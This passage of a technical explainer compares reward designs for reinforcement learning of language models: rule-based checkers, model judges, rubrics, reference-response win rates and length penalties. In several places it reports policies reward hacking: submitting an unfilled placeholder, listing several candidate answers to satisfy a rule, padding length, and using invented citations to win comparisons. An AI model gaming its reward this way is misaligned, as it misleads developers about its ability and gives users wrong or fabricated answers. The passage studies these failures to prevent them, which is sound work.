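Training the small judge mattered more. When the researchers used soft rewards from the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy's score fell to 10.9 percent with REINFORCE and 0.3 percent with RLOO, both worse than before training. They blame the judge's underconfidence, meaning that it gave correct answers too low a probability. With GRPO, which rescales the rewards in each group, the same judge led to a score of 27.1 percent, as good as with the 72B judge. Rescaling would help if the rewards were uniformly too low. But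 low rewards alone should only slow learning, so they do not fully explain why the policy got worse.

### More training data

The researchers also varied the number of training questions, using RLOO and binary rewards. Because the rewards were binary, soft scoring cannot explain any difference from the rule.

| Training questions | Exam questions, rule | Exam questions, 7B judge | School math, rule | School math, 7B judge |
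|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2 | 30.8 | 58.2 | 63.4 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| 60,000 | 20.1 | 33.3 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 80,000 | 18.0 | 34.6 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 65.0 |

Accuracy on the exam questions rose steadily with the judge but fell almost to the starting model's 15.0 percent with the rule. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* says that rules fail to adapt to large and varied data, but does not test why accuracy fell. One possible cause is that the rule rejected correct answers. Another is that the rule in the 2025 version only checked whether the reference text appeared in the answer, so a policy could satisfy it by listing several candidates.

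Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the test answers for all these exam scores, and the 7B judge had learned from its verdicts. A policy that learned to produce wrong answers both models accept would therefore get a higher test score. Other benchmarks are less exposed to this problem because many of their questions have numerical or multiple-choice answers, and the judge's advantage over the rule was much smaller on them. Policies trained on the exam questions with the judge averaged 50.6 percent on five math benchmarks and 34.0 percent on three general ones, compared with 49.6 and 31.7 percent for policies trained with the rule.

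The 7B judge also worked less well with a different policy. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on school math with RLOO, the model scored 49.3 percent with the rule and 49.7 with the 72B judge, but only 40.6 with the 7B judge's soft rewards and 23.1 with its binary ones. The 7B judge had learned from a Qwen model's responses and may have misjudged answers written in another style.

### Hard cases

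*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurately judges check single responses against reference answers. The main test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people labeled every response. VerifyBench-Hard contains 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two. People judged 709 of these responses to be wrong.

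| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program (math-verify) | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.4 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| 7B judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* | 94.0 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.8 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2 | 86.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Rejecting every response | 50.0 | 70.9 |

On the hard set, GPT-4o and the 7B judge did little better than a judge that rejects everything. The rule-based program beat both, probably because it rejects so many answers and most of the answers in this set are wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score of 62.4 percent is better than it looks, because the model was one of the five that Yan and colleagues used to find the hard cases. When five judges split three to two, at most three are right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 60 percent.

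DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were not among the five. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, but R1 reasons at length before answering. R1 scored 0.4 points higher than V3 on the main test and 6.9 points higher on the hard one. The gap between ByteDance's two judges was likewise small on familiar examples and large on hard cases.

Many errors came from judging an answer's form instead of its meaning. Judges rejected answers that listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. GPT-4o correctly judged 87.1 percent of answers with several values and 78.1 percent of equations. Reference answers still help a great deal. When Yan and colleagues removed them from the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the main test fell from 95.8 to 78.9 percent.

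A judge can err by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. Yan and colleagues noticed that larger models tended to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones.

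### When the reference is a list

A four-word exam answer leaves little doubt about what a response must contain, but a longer reference answer may list several items or describe something only in part. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with science questions whose answers a rule could not check. Their judge, Qwen3-4B, compared the policy's final answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 0 or 1.

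In one case, the judge rejected an adequate answer about leiomyoma, a benign muscle tumor, because it left out secondary details such as where the tumors usually occur. In another, the reference answer listed anemia, blood loss, chronic diseases and hemolysis (the destruction of red blood cells), while the policy's answer listed iron deficiency anemia, vitamin B12 or folate deficiency, and bone marrow disorders. The judge accepted the policy's answer, although Chen, Lin and colleagues count only one match out of four. Vitamin deficiencies and marrow disorders can also cause anemia, so the right verdict depends on whether the reference list is complete and whether an answer has to include all of it, and the reference answer doesn't specify either.

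Training on 100,000 such questions with this judge lowered the policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.5 to 42.7 percent. Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking and false positives. In an early run, the policy learned to submit an unfilled placeholder as its answer. They used a small judge with its thinking mode turned off, so a stronger judge might not fail in the same way.

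Their remedy keeps the comparison with the reference answer but adds a rubric. OpenAI's o3 wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The same 4B judge decides whether the final answer is correct and whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of these checks that the response passes:

R = (w_ans × j_ans + Σ w_i × j_i) / (w_ans + Σ w_i)

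Here j_ans is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and j_i is defined the same way for criterion i. The final answer has a weight of 4. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9.

The answer check does not outweigh the whole rubric, although Chen, Lin and colleagues call it dominant. One question in their data asks what distinguishes archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles and birds, from other reptiles. Its rubric has four essential criteria, four important ones, two optional ones and four pitfalls, with a total weight of 11, and the answer check adds 4. A response with the wrong final answer that passes every other check would receive 11/15, or 0.73, while one with the right answer that passes half the rubric by weight would receive 9.5/15, or 0.63. To prevent this, Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest an optional limit that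 generally keeps the reward at or below 0.5 unless the final answer is correct.

They compared this reward with several others, starting from the same model each time.

| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 47.5 |
| Judge with reference answer only | 100,000 open-ended | 42.7 |
| Rubric only | 100,000 open-ended | 48.7 |
| Answer check and rubric | 100,000 open-ended | 50.8 |
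| Rule | 100,000 rule-checkable | 52.4 |
| Rule for some, answer check and rubric for others | 100,000 rule-checkable, 53,000 open-ended | 54.2 |

The rubric-only reward encouraged the policy to collect partial credit. After 100 training steps, its responses averaged more than 8,192 tokens, compared with about 6,300 under the rule. The rubric-only rewards were also closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 1,000 responses, compared with 0.24 when the answer check was added. Chen, Lin and colleagues say that these small gaps gave the policy less to learn from. GRPO enlarges small gaps, so their size alone should not weaken an update. But when rewards are close, a judge's mistake on a single criterion can more easily change which response ranks higher.

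The combined reward also did better than the other two judge-based rewards on GPQA-General, a version of the same questions without answer options. The model trained with it scored 23.6 percent, compared with 18.7 for the rubric alone and 9.8 for the reference answer alone. The paper gives the starting model's score as 16.3 percent in one place and 24.6 in another, so the size of any improvement is unclear. On GPQA-Diamond, training on rule-checkable questions worked better than training on open-ended ones with any of the three judge-based rewards. Adding open-ended questions to the rule-checkable ones raised the score by 1.8 points, though that run also used more questions.

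## Comparing a response with a fixed reference response: Step 3.5 Flash

A request for a cover letter or a travel plan has no correct answer for a judge to check the response against. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, instead gives its judge a reference response, and the judge estimates how likely the policy's response is to beat it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (February 2026) describes this method and StepFun's language model of the same name, which has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion for each token.

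### Tasks with a checkable result

The comparison is only one of StepFun's sources of reward. Programs grade logic problems, instruction following and code. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, checks answers to science and mathematics questions. It was also the most accurate checker in the VerifyBench results above.

This verifier receives the question, the policy's solution and a reference answer. StepFun prompts it to first reject any solution that is incomplete, lacks a clear final answer or keeps repeating itself. The verifier then compares the final answer with the reference answer, allowing for rounding. If the two match, it checks each step of the solution and rejects the solution if it finds an error. On a question with several parts, the policy earns the reward only if it answers every part correctly.

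Over 450 steps of training, an internal StepFun model did 2.0 percent better on average with model-based verifiers than with math-verify, a rule-based program. A model-based verifier can recognize more phrasings of a correct answer than math-verify, and it also rejects faulty reasoning. The comparison does not separate these two effects.

StepFun also trains its model to search for information and write research reports. For search tasks, a language model scores how well the entities in the answer match the expected ones. For reports, a judge marks each criterion of a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Experts often disagreed with the middle mark, so StepFun converts the three marks into two reward values. StepFun says training then moved faster toward what experts prefer.

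### From a comparison to a win rate

The judge for open-ended tasks is a pairwise GenRM that reasons before it decides. It compares the policy's response with a fixed reference response and outputs a confidence score, s, which is higher the more likely the policy's response is to win. StepFun converts this score into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry model. If s stands for the gap between the underlying scores of the two responses, the reward uses the same function σ as the loss for scalar reward models:

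reward = σ(s)

A reward of 0.5 means the policy's response is as good as the reference. The formula from Mahan and colleagues in the first section works in the opposite direction, converting a win probability into an unbounded score.

To control length, StepFun subtracts a penalty from the judge's confidence score before converting the score to a win rate. In an example with invented numbers, a response with a score of 1.2 has a win rate of 0.77. If the response is too long and the penalty is 0.5, the score falls to 0.7 and the win rate to 0.67. The table applies the same penalty to other scores.

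| Confidence score | Win rate | Win rate after a penalty of 0.5 | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The length penalty lowers the reward most when the two responses are close in quality. It barely affects a response that is much better than its reference, even a long one. StepFun reports that the penalty still keeps responses from growing excessively long, a common problem in training against judges.

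The win rate also limits how much the policy gains from raising an already high score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) applies the same function to scalar reward models because it is bounded, steepest at zero and nearly flat as its output approaches 1. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. A policy that finds a flaw in the judge therefore gains little from exploiting it further once its score is high.

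This protection depends partly on the training algorithm. GRPO would enlarge the small differences between high win rates when it rescales the rewards. StepFun instead subtracts the prediction of a second model, called a critic, from the reward and does not rescale the result. Win rates suit a critic because 0.5 means the same thing for every prompt.

For tasks based on human preferences, StepFun samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts at a time. Comparing each response with a fixed reference takes 4,096 comparisons, while comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt would take 14,336.

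StepFun gives a reward of zero to any response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, regardless of how it compares with the reference. Every win rate is above zero, so such a response gets a lower reward than one that clearly loses to the reference. Without this rule, a response could win its comparison because an invented source makes it look better researched than the reference.

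StepFun treated these faults slightly differently in *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), its January report on a smaller model that also accepts images as input. Only fabricated references or links reduce the reward to zero, while overconfidence and mixed languages incur penalties. Models carry out these checks and can make mistakes. If a model classifies a real but obscure source as fabricated, a good response loses its entire reward.

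### Training the judge

StepFun further fine-tunes its own supervised fine-tuned chat model on judging prompts. It then trains this judge by reinforcement learning on pairs of responses with a known preference. The loss resembles the one for scalar reward models, −log σ(s), where s is positive if the judge favors the preferred response.

The judge is penalized more for a wrong verdict with a large score than for one with a small score, so it learns to give large scores only when it is likely to be right. A reward based only on whether the verdict is correct would not distinguish a narrow win from a clear one.

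A judge can reach a correct preference through bad reasoning. Suppose it compares two summaries of a medical study and picks the first, matching the human label, but its only reason is a false claim that the second misstates the number of patients. Training on the preference alone would reinforce this reasoning. StepFun therefore adds a verifier, MetaRM, that checks for such cases and lowers the judge's training reward when it finds one. This is one of several ways to supervise a judge's rationale.

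Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the judge trained with MetaRM outperformed the one trained without it by 0.5 to 3 percent on every benchmark. StepFun ran this comparison on an internal model, as it did the comparison with math-verify. A gain of 3 percent would be useful, but one of 0.5 percent could be ordinary variation between runs. StepFun gives no such figures for the length penalty or the zero-reward rules, so their contribution is unknown.

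### What the reference contributes

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a reference response helps. They trained a 7B model on long-form writing, with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus as the judge. A response earned a reward of 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This training raised the policy's score on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, from 83.7 to 87.0. When the judge instead rated each response alone during training, the policy reached 84.5.

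Lei and colleagues always put the policy's response second instead of judging each pair in both orders. This halves the number of judgments. The policy's response also has to win from the position the judge favors less, so some responses lose although they are as good as the reference. The judge's agreement with human judges was 0.75.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a report on a model for companionship chats, describes a similar test with a scalar reward model, WorldPM-72B. When the raw score served as the reward, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples, with rewards and response lengths both rising sharply. When the reward was the probability of beating a fixed reference response, reward hacking began after about 4,000 samples.

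The reference itself may contribute little to this delay. A scalar model scores each response separately, so subtracting the reference's score shifts every reward for that prompt by the same amount, and GRPO cancels that shift when it subtracts the group mean. Only the effect of σ remains, which compresses high scores. A pairwise GenRM is different because it evaluates both texts together, and the reference may contain a useful point that the policy's response lacks.

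Echo-N1 also tested a reward that depended only on whether the response won or lost. With the scalar model, reward hacking began later under this reward than when the reward was the probability. Once a response wins, making it longer does not increase the reward. The result raises some doubt about StepFun's continuous win rate, but Echo-N1 did not repeat the test with a generative judge.

### Counting a tie as a win

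*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how Shopee, an online marketplace in Southeast Asia, uses a reward of 0 or 1 for its model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. An 8B judge writes criteria and an evaluation, then answers "A", "B" or "TIE". A response earns 1 if it beats or ties with the reference and 0 otherwise. Shopee uses this judge for open-ended shopping tasks and uses programs to check tasks with definite labels.

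Shopee trained the judge on a general collection of preferences, to which it added 19,000 examples from online shopping and 6,000 ties. The judge was right 83.8 percent of the time on Shopee's own test set, compared with 64.3 percent for the 8B scalar model it replaced. On ties, the judge was right 98.8 percent of the time and the scalar model 51.2 percent. A scalar model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so its result on ties depends partly on how close two scores must be to count as equal.

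Shopee wanted to prevent what it calls advantage flipping, in which a response near the group's average receives an advantage with the wrong sign. When several responses are about equally good, small errors in a scalar model's scores can push some above the mean and others below it. Under Shopee's rule, all responses that match the reference earn 1, so these errors no longer matter. A good response still gets a negative advantage if the judge mistakes a tie for a loss, so Shopee overstates the rule's effect when it says the rule "fundamentally prevents" flipping.

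The rule also gives the policy no incentive to beat the reference rather than match it. Suppose two of eight responses beat the reference, three equal it and three are worse. Under GRPO, the five that beat or equal it all get an advantage of 0.77. If a tie got a reward of 0.5, as in the scheme of Lei and colleagues, the two better responses would get an advantage of 1.44 and the three ties 0.16.

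### Several references instead of one

A plain verdict against a single reference can only sort responses into two or three classes. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), short for ranking-based reward construction, gets finer distinctions by comparing each response with several references, called anchors. Its lead author also led the work on GRAM, which used the probability of the winning letter as the reward.

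Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this probability makes a poor reward. Once a judge has written out why response A is better, it gives the letter "A" a probability close to 1, whether A is slightly better or much better. The probability also measures the judge's confidence, not the size of the difference between the responses, so it can be close to 1 just because the other response has a single spelling mistake.

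In the anchor-guided method, a fixed copy of the model generates eight anchor responses for each prompt. The judge compares every sampled response with every anchor, and each win earns 0.1, so a response that beats six anchors gets 0.6. The reward depends on the number of wins, not on the judge's stated confidence.

A second method, self-competitive ranking, needs no anchors. The judge compares the policy's responses with one another, and each response receives a reward for every other response it beats. The verdicts can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When the judge compares each pair several times, the method accepts the verdicts with the largest majorities first and reverses any that would complete a cycle.

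Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preferences, then used each to train a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for 8B reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. The first three benchmarks test open-ended chat and the last tests mathematics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
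|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability of winning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Both ranking methods beat the other rewards on all four benchmarks. With a 3B judge and a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, the anchors raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.9 to 34.5. The 0.7-point gap between the two ranking methods is less certain, because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts and a score near 40 has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

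The gain over the probability reward may not come from ranking alone. The probability reward used one reference, which the policy produced, as in *GRAM*. The anchor method used eight, so it had eight times as many comparisons to average out the judge's errors. A fairer test would average the win probabilities over the same eight anchors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* averages over several references in this way with scalar models.

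Anchors increase the number of comparisons in the main experiments of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who present them as a way to reduce it. Eight responses and eight anchors require 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing all eight responses with one another requires 28. With eight votes each, the 64 comparisons become 512 verdicts. Anchors save computation only when the policy samples many responses and there are few anchors. Performance levelled off or fell slightly with 256 anchors, possibly because many of them were nearly the same.

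### When the policy overtakes its reference

A reference that was hard to beat at the start of training may become easy to beat later. Under Shopee's rule, the reward then no longer separates better responses from worse ones. If every response has the same chance of at least equalling the reference, and the verdicts are independent, the expected share of groups in which all responses earn 1 is that chance raised to the power of the group size.

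| Chance of equalling or beating the reference | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

Shopee had this problem across its whole reward system, with both prompts that were too easy and prompts that were too hard. It removed prompts that smaller models consistently solved, sampled more responses per prompt, and added penalties for length and repetition so that rewards would differ. Sampling more responses reduced the rate of prompts without a signal by 17 percent. After these changes, about 5 percent of the groups of responses still had identical rewards, so Shopee changed how it calculates advantages to learn something from them. As the table shows, larger groups help less as the policy improves relative to the reference.

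The training signal from StepFun's win rate fades more gradually. Responses with confidence scores of 3 and 4 still get different rewards, 0.95 and 0.98, but that gap is about an eighth of the gap between scores of 0 and 1. Using several anchors of different quality can delay the problem further, because a policy that beats the weakest may still lose to the strongest. In the anchor method, however, all eight anchors come from the same fixed model, so a much better policy will eventually beat them all.

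A stronger reference does not always give better results. Lei and colleagues trained their 7B policy against fixed references from different sources and measured the results on WritingBench.

| Source of the reference responses | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy itself | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best reference for each prompt | 82.51 |

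With the strongest references, the policy rarely beat them early in training and ended up worse than it began. Lei and colleagues also warn that weak references stop progress once the policy beats them easily. Their results support this less well, since training with the policy's own responses as references scored only 0.18 points below the best-performing choice, about as much as scores varied between evaluation runs. A longer run might have shown a larger difference.

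Their remedy is to replace a prompt's reference once the policy has beaten it. Each prompt has its own list of references in order of quality, beginning with a response from the policy before training. This method raised the average score on three writing benchmarks from 82.2 to 84.5, compared with 83.4 for training without a schedule and 83.8 for a fixed schedule with two levels of difficulty.

Under this schedule, a single verdict that wrongly favors the policy is enough to bring in a harder reference, and the method never goes back to an easier one. Once the policy beats the last reference, that reference stays in place, and the reward can again become too easy to earn.

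References from the current policy avoid this limit because they improve as the policy does. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) randomly picks one of the policy's responses to each prompt as the reference for the others. With eight responses and each pair judged in both orders, this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 56 needed for all pairs.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues object that moving references make training unstable, because the same response gets a lower reward as the references improve. But if the rewards of all eight responses fall by the same amount, GRPO's advantages stay the same. Their own self-competitive ranking also compares responses with a moving standard, and it did almost as well as fixed anchors on AlpacaEval 2.

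A moving reference has a different weakness. If all eight responses to a prompt are poor, the best one still wins its comparisons and gets a positive advantage. A good fixed reference would beat all eight, and Shopee's rule would then give none of them credit.

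## Controlling length and checking constraints: MiniMax-M1 and robust rubric rewards

Judges often favor long responses, so a policy trained against such a judge learns to write long ones. The Chinese company MiniMax had this problem while training a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. Its report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), describes the rewards used in training, the length problem and how the company addressed it.

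MiniMax began reinforcement learning with mathematics, logic and programming, where rules set the reward. It then gradually mixed in 25,000 general tasks that need a judge. When a task has a reference answer, the judge grades how well the response agrees with that answer on a five-grade scale. MiniMax tested this judge on a human-labeled benchmark that included many answers that rule-based programs misjudge. It also had the judge pick the best of several responses and measured how far its picks fell short of a perfect judge's.

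For tasks without a correct answer, such as creative writing, the judge compares the response with a reference response. The reward is −1 if the response is worse, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better. Several models write candidate references, and MiniMax chooses among them with a Swiss-style tournament. If the prompt sets explicit constraints, a rule checks them and the judge assesses quality. MiniMax gives no formula for combining the two scores.

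### How a preference for length spreads

MiniMax found that its judges favored longer outputs even when a concise one was better. It first tried to correct this before training the policy by giving the judges examples with a wider range of lengths and quality, adding adversarial examples and changing the judges' architecture. These corrections and the accompanying offline tests often failed to prevent the problem once reinforcement learning began.

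MiniMax doesn't explain why, but two causes are likely. An offline test uses a fixed set of responses, while the policy keeps changing and may start producing responses of lengths the test didn't cover. Training also amplifies small preferences in the judge. Suppose eight responses are all as good as the reference, so each should score 0, but the judge gives the two longest 1. MiniMax's training algorithm computes advantages as GRPO does, so the two longest responses get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. The whole update then favors length, even though the judge scored six of the eight responses correctly.

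MiniMax therefore monitors length during training. If responses get longer and earn more reward without solving more tasks or reasoning more deeply, it immediately recalibrates the judge. It also shapes, clips and normalizes rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores, but these measures cannot remove the bias. A comparison has only three possible scores, which leaves little to clip, and normalizing within a group can enlarge a small gap between scores.

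The report gives no figures for the size of the bias, the number of recalibrations or the effect of any remedy. Its account is useful evidence that offline correction can fail, but it doesn't establish how well monitoring works.

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, do give figures for a smaller system, an 8B policy that judges its own responses in pairs. Without length control, the average length of its news summaries passed 1,000 tokens within a few training iterations. With length control, it stayed around 600. Their method counts only comparisons in which the winner's length is within 20 percent of the loser's, and multiplies each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 500-token response that beats a 550-token one earns 1.1, but if the longer one wins, it earns 0.91. The 20 percent limit also discards cases where a much longer response won because it was more complete.

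Responses can grow longer without the policy exploiting its judge. When NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) against a generative judge, responses grew quickly, but most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer, and the judge never saw that reasoning. NVIDIA compares this with models that learn to think longer on hard problems. It still wanted to cut the extra reasoning because chat prompts rarely need much.

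### Length bias in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length bias persists in five discriminative reward models, four of them recent and strong. Each school math problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer rewritten to about 477 words. The table shows how often, in percent, each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column shows the result after a correction described below.

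| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

The older model had the familiar bias toward longer answers. It could not tell right answers from wrong ones of equal length, but it chose the correct answer 83.7 percent of the time when that answer was longer. The four newer models often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. A small model wrote the long versions and may have padded them with poor explanations, which could account for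 some of the drop.

The correction works inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal vectors for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and scale the result to unit length. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. Before the model computes its score from a vector h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

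The correction narrowed the gap for all five models, although for the Llama-based Skywork model the gain on long answers was not statistically significant. The method relies on a single vector from which the model computes the score. A generative judge writes hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and length could influence any of them, so the method would need changes to work on such judges. The study did not measure how large the bias is in generative judges.

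### Penalties, bonuses and their side effects

Developers can adjust the reward for length without changing the judge, as StepFun did with its penalty on the confidence score. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA compares lengths within each group of 16 responses. The shortest answer gets a weight of 1, the longest 0 and the others a value in between. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average weight from each weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the judge's score, which usually lies between 1 and 5. It does the same for the length of the reasoning, and gives a further 0.5 to the shortest response if its quality is in the top fifth of the group. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30 percent during training without a loss of accuracy.

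The adjustment can reverse the judge's ranking when scores are close. The table applies the formula for answer length to four invented responses, without the extra bonus.

| Answer length (tokens) | Judge's score | Length adjustment | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 | +0.22 | 4.22 |
| 300 | 4.1 | +0.09 | 4.19 |
| 400 | 4.0 | −0.03 | 3.97 |
| 600 | 4.2 | −0.28 | 3.92 |

The mean is 4.075 before and after the adjustment. The 600-token answer had the highest score but now falls below the mean, so training makes it less likely. The 200-token answer rises from below the mean to above it, so training makes it more likely. The adjustments also don't depend on how large the differences in length are. If the four answers had 300, 301, 302 and 304 tokens, the adjustments would be the same.

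Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often such reversals happen. They used GR³, a method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) that multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty. On the same stored responses, GR³ reversed the sign of 11.73 percent of advantages when the quality scores were graded, but only 0.30 percent when they were pass or fail. The difference between a pass and a fail is usually too large for the length factor to outweigh.

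Their alternative, QGLAS, computes advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average length of that subset. In the example above, only the 300-token answer would get a bonus. The 600-token answer would keep its positive advantage, and the other two answers' advantages would stay negative. The bonus shrinks when the favored responses clearly differ in quality.

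The next table shows their results for GLM-4.7-Flash, trained against a scalar reward model. GRLC is NVIDIA's method from Nemotron 3 Nano. Programs check the answers on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers on the other two benchmarks.

| Training | IFBench | Hard chat prompts | Creative writing | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 6,571 |
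| Quality reward only | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 37.3 | 49.2 | 77.9 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 4,904 |

QGLAS cut length by 32 percent and kept 98.4 percent of the average gain from training on quality alone, while GR³ and GRLC kept about 70 percent. These results used a scalar model, but the reversals come from the arithmetic of rewards and can occur with any judge that gives graded scores.

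Controlling length remains an open problem. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026) reports that both reasoning and answers still grew considerably longer during reinforcement learning. Stronger length penalties in the part of training that used a generative judge helped control this growth. Accuracy was better when NVIDIA alternately tightened and loosened both the penalties and its treatment of responses cut off at the length limit. NVIDIA gives no separate figures for this schedule.

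### When preference and instructions conflict

Although the GLM table shows an average gain, training on the quality reward lowered the IFBench score from 53.0 to 40.1, and none of the length-control methods recovered it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar decline on IFEval, another test with programmatic checks. NVIDIA attributes that decline partly to a reward model that encouraged qualities people like at the expense of strict constraints, and suggests that a stronger generative reward model might handle both.

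In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei trained a policy that answers questions about images, and divided the grading between a judge and code. Each question has its own rubric, and each criterion in the rubric is either verifiable or fuzzy. For a verifiable criterion, the judge only extracts a value from the response, such as a number, a time or a list of names, and code compares that value with the target. For a fuzzy criterion, the judge reads a reference text and assigns credit of 0, 0.5 or 1 itself.

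The judge never receives the target of a verifiable criterion, because it might copy the target instead of finding the policy's answer. It doesn't receive the image either, because it could work out the answer itself and attribute that answer to the policy.

In one of their examples, the question is which component in a power plant diagram uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer is "Boiler". The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length and added that its exact label depends on the terminology. A judge that assigned credit directly gave full marks because the description fitted a boiler. The extractor found no named component and returned an empty string, which the code scored as 0. This strictness could also penalize a good synonym, such as "steam generator", unless the rubric lists it as an alternative.

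### A prompt with three demands

Suppose a user asks whether tea causes dehydration, and the policy must reply in at most 150 words, cite exactly two sources and be courteous.

A program should check the length without help from a language model, although the developer has to specify whether the source list counts toward the limit. A program can also count sources if they appear as links or numbered references. If they appear only in ordinary prose, the judge first has to list the distinct sources, because a reply may mention one trial twice. The program then checks that the list has two entries. Yu and colleagues' code compares text, expressions, times, lists and image coordinates, so it would need new functions to measure length and count sources.

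Asking the judge whether there are exactly two sources, and using code only to confirm that it answered "yes", would leave the decision to the judge. Yu and colleagues forbid criteria of this kind. Counting the sources can't establish that they exist or support the reply, which would take a search.

Tone is for the judge alone. No word list can reliably separate courtesy from sarcasm, so the judge reads the reply and assigns credit.

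Yu and colleagues mark each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. In the table, all three demands are essential and have equal weight. The table leaves out a step that rescales scores within each group.

| Reply | Words | Sources | Tone credit | Average credit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 142 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
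| B | 171 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 138 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| D | 120 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A judge with a length bias might rank reply B first, but the word count disqualifies it. The bias could still affect how the judge ranks replies below the limit, for instance if it finds a 149-word reply more courteous than an equally polite one of 90 words. The rule for essential criteria also prevents the problem in Chen, Lin and colleagues' weighted rubric, where other criteria could outweigh a wrong final answer.

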